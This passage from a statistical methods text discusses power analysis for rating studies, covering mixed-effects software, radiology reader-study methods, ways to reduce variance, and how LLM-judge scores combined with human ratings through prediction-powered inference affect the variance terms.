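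Suppose the researcher plans for 23 raters with 11 items each, but the variance of the rater slopes is twice as large as expected. Power to detect a difference of 0.10 then falls from 81% to about 65%. If the researcher had known the true variance, the cheapest design would have used 37 raters with eight items each, at a cost of 666 instead of 483.

### Software

Few researchers do these calculations. Murayama, Usami and Sakaki (2022), in *Summary-statistics-based power analysis*, reviewed 135 articles that relied mainly on mixed-effects models, all from a psychology journal that required authors to justify their sample size. Only 4.4% reported a power analysis that properly accounted for repeated measurements. One reason is that most tools require variances that published papers don't report.

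Murayama and colleagues propose a method that needs only the t-value and the number of raters from an earlier study. The method treats the t-value as the result of a simple test on each rater's average difference. Dividing it by the square root of the number of raters gives the difference in standard deviations, which an ordinary power calculator can use to find how many raters a new study needs. For example, if an earlier study with 61 raters reported a t-value of 2.40, a new study needs about 85 raters for 80% power.

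The earlier t-value is uncertain, and large t-values are more likely to be published. Murayama and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a 60% confidence interval instead. For a t-value of 2.40, the lower end is 1.56, which raises the required number of raters from 85 to about 199.

This method works only when each rater has their own items. If raters share items, the researcher cannot tell from a single t-value how much of the error came from raters and how much from items. Each new rater must also score at least as many items as each earlier rater did, unless the researcher knows the rater slope variance and makes a further adjustment.

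Jake Westfall's web calculators cover shared items. They apply formulas like the one used here to several standard layouts, and immediately give the power or the required number of participants. The researcher has to supply every variance and code the two conditions the way the calculator does. The formulas assume equal workloads and normally distributed scores.

The R package simr estimates power by simulation, so it can handle irregular layouts. It can build a model from assumed values, even without pilot data. Its main drawback is that plotting power for many combinations of raters and items can take hours. When Murayama and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in simr for each combination in a nested design, the results were very close to those of their own method.

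Another R package, mixedpower, takes a model built in simr and estimates power for several numbers of participants. In the first example from the workshop materials, each participant responds to ten words, and the model has no term for words. The reported power is 55.7% with 40 participants and 84.8% with 80, close to the 55% and 85% given by the variance formula.

In the second example, everyone responds to the same ten words, five common and five rare, and log response times vary between words with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the two groups of words then has a standard error of at least 0.5, however many people take part. Power to detect a true difference of 0.2 should therefore stay near 10%, but the reported power rises from about 14% with 40 people to 40% with 200.

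The reported figures are close to what the program would produce if it drew new word effects for each additional ten people, the number in the original dataset. Whatever the cause, the same error in a rating study would hide how a small set of shared items limits power. Researchers who use mixedpower with shared items should check the results against the formula. If they plan to use only a few raters, they should also change the significance cutoff, which the workshop examples set at 2.

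### How radiology plans reader studies

Radiologists face a similar problem when they compare two imaging methods, or doctors' performance with and without software that marks suspicious areas. They call the raters "readers" and the items "cases". A multi-reader, multi-case study treats both as random samples, because a regulator wants to know how other doctors will do with other patients.

The outcome is usually a measure of accuracy such as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The measure compares cases with each other, so the analyst has no difference for each case to put into an ordinary mixed-effects model.

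Obuchowski and Rockette solved this problem in 1995. Their method first calculates the accuracy of each reader under each condition. It then estimates how much these accuracies would vary together if the study had used other cases, for example by leaving out one case at a time. Finally, it runs an analysis of variance on the accuracies and enlarges the error term to allow for the cases that readers share. With *J* readers who all read every case, the variance of the difference between two conditions is:

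$$\frac{2}{J}\left[\sigma_{TR}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - \text{Cov}_1 + (J-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right]$$

Here σ²_TR is the variance in how well individual readers do under a particular condition, and σ²_ε is the variance in one reader's accuracy due to the choice of cases and noise. The covariances measure the error that two accuracies share. Cov₁ is for one reader under both conditions, Cov₂ is for two readers under the same condition, and Cov₃ is for two readers under different conditions.

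For a plain average score, this is the same as the formula for rating studies. The reader term 2σ²_TR equals the variance of the rater slopes, and 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃) equals the item term. A researcher can therefore use the Obuchowski–Rockette method for rating studies whose outcome is not an average, such as how well raters can tell human writing from machine writing.

To plan a study, radiologists take these quantities from a pilot or an earlier study and calculate power for different numbers of readers and cases. Doubling the number of cases roughly halves σ²_ε and the covariances but leaves the reader term unchanged. With few readers, the degrees of freedom also affect power, and Hillis later derived a better approximation for them.

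The US Food and Drug Administration recommends multi-reader, multi-case studies in its guidance on testing computer-aided detection software. The guidance notes that, for a given number of cases, power is greatest when every reader reads every case under both conditions. Nested layouts have the advantage when the number of ratings is fixed instead. Cases with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, so radiologists get as many readings as they can from each one. A researcher with thousands of available prompts has less reason to collect many ratings of each.

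### Reducing the variance

Reducing variance can increase power without collecting more ratings. With *c* = 10 and the "high variance" figures, halving the variance of the rater slopes would cut the cost of the cheapest design by about 26%, and halving the residual variance would cut it by about 25%. But with three raters and 100 items, reducing the residual variance would barely increase power.

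Clear instructions, worked examples and a short training session can reduce the residual variance by helping raters use the scale consistently across items. They can also reduce the variation in rater slopes by resolving disagreements about what counts as quality. But instructions can also remove disagreement that the researcher wanted to measure. If raters are told to ignore length, a preference for longer answers will no longer affect the scores, and the result may not predict what untrained users prefer.

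Rating outputs in pairs removes differences in raters' harshness at no extra cost, as long as the researcher randomises which system's output comes first. Giving raters equal workloads usually helps too, although it did not in one of Riley and colleagues' two datasets. On a crowdsourcing site, the researcher can cap the number of items per person so that a few fast workers don't supply most of the ratings.

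### Adding scores from a language model

Language models can score thousands of outputs cheaply, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 combine such scores with a smaller number of human ratings. Most use a version of prediction-powered inference, which uses the model's scores to correct an average of human ratings. In a comparison of two systems, people rate both outputs on some items, and a model (the "judge") scores both outputs on those items and on many others. The estimate is:

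$$\hat d = \bar d_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{extra}} - \bar g_{\text{rated}})$$

The first term is the average difference in the human ratings. The other two are the judge's average differences on the extra items and on the items that people rated, and λ is a weight. If the judge favours B by 0.08 on the rated items but by only 0.05 on the extra ones, the rated items probably suited B unusually well, so with λ = 1 the estimate moves down by 0.03. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

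The correction works on the item term. If raters share *n* items, the judge scores *N* extra ones, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's differences and the item slopes, the best weight changes the item term to:

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

The rater and residual terms stay the same, because the judge's scores contain no information about which people happened to take part or when their attention lapsed.

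How much this helps depends on the layout. With three raters and 100 items, the item term is 4% of the variance, so even a perfect judge with unlimited extra items would reduce the standard error by just 2%. With 30 raters who all score the same ten items, the item term is 70% of the variance. A judge with ρ² = 0.7 could then lower the minimum detectable difference from 0.15 to about 0.11, although ten items are too few to estimate the best weight well.

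Published planning formulas can make the benefit look much larger. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. When two systems are being compared, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the humans' score differences between the systems, which may be quite different from the correlation between their scores.

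In three medical datasets, the reduction in the number of labels needed ranged from large to negligible. At best, accurate predictions of cell type cut the number from 785 to 306. Predictions of blood pressure with an R² of about 0.25 cut it from 187 to 142. For melanoma, which appeared in only 1.8% of the images, the best model cut it from 1,334 to 1,296.

The rule assumes independent labels, and Chen and colleagues leave clustered data to future work. Suppose a study has three raters and 100 items, and the analyst compares each item's average rating with the judge's difference. In the "high variance" setting, a judge that predicted the item slopes perfectly would have an R² of 0.30. The rule would give a saving of 30%, which is correct for the average preference of those three raters, but for people in general the variance would fall by only 4%.

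Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a similar formula for the number of human reviews. A study that would need 200 reviews without a judge needs only 65 if the judge scores 2,000 items and explains 70% of the variance (R² = 0.70). Even with unlimited judge scores, it needs at least 60, because the other 30% of the variance remains unexplained. Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates R² leads to too few human reviews. The formula covers a single human rater and treats that person's ratings as the standard, so it does not allow for disagreement among raters.

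If the judge's scores correlate too weakly with the human ratings, the corrected estimate with a weight of 1 has a larger variance than the human average alone (*No Free Lunch*, 2025). The researcher can choose a better weight, but has to estimate it from the same few human ratings.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to decide whether a judge is worth using by first estimating how many human ratings the combined human ratings and judge scores would be equivalent to. The benefit grows with the number of judge scores per human rating. The paper also recommends tuning the judge on separate items, choosing at random which items people will rate, and collecting human ratings for every system on those items. The judge's scores need correcting even if the judge agrees closely with people.

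A simpler use of the judge's scores may give most of the benefit. The researcher can sort the items into groups by score before anyone rates them, and draw the same proportion from each. This prevents the human sample from containing, by chance, too many items that suit one system. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. With ten groups, adding a correction like the one above reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in the main comparisons.

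Liu and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of sampling. Using a small pilot to decide which groups need more ratings sometimes helped, but not in most of the preference comparisons. They measured how closely each method reproduced the average of the existing human judgements, so their results also concern the choice of items rather than raters.

Some researchers describe an LLM judge as worth a certain number of people. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the ratings of a GPT-5 judge matched the average opinion about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants. Averaging several runs of the judge improved the match only slightly, while adding more people improved it a lot. Repeated runs average out the judge's random variation but not its consistent preferences, just as extra items do for a single rater. So a judge that is "worth two raters" in this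 sense does not add two to the number of raters in the variance formula.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the method to grouped data, such as several ratings from one person. They tested it on 67,062 video frames from 2,266 television news broadcasts, which a face-recognition program searched for the Japanese prime minister. When the analysis ignored the grouping of frames within broadcasts, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting, which had few labelled broadcasts.

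The predictions helped little when people had labelled some frames in most of the broadcasts. They reduced the typical error by 17% when people had labelled 5% of the frames, and by at most 5% when people had labelled more. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, just as most of the error in a study with three raters comes from which people took part.

The predictions were far more useful when people had labelled a few broadcasts completely and the program supplied predictions for all the others, which cut the typical error by about half. To shrink the rater term in the same way, a language model would have to predict how particular people who have rated nothing would differ in their preferences, and a judge that gives each output one score does not do this.
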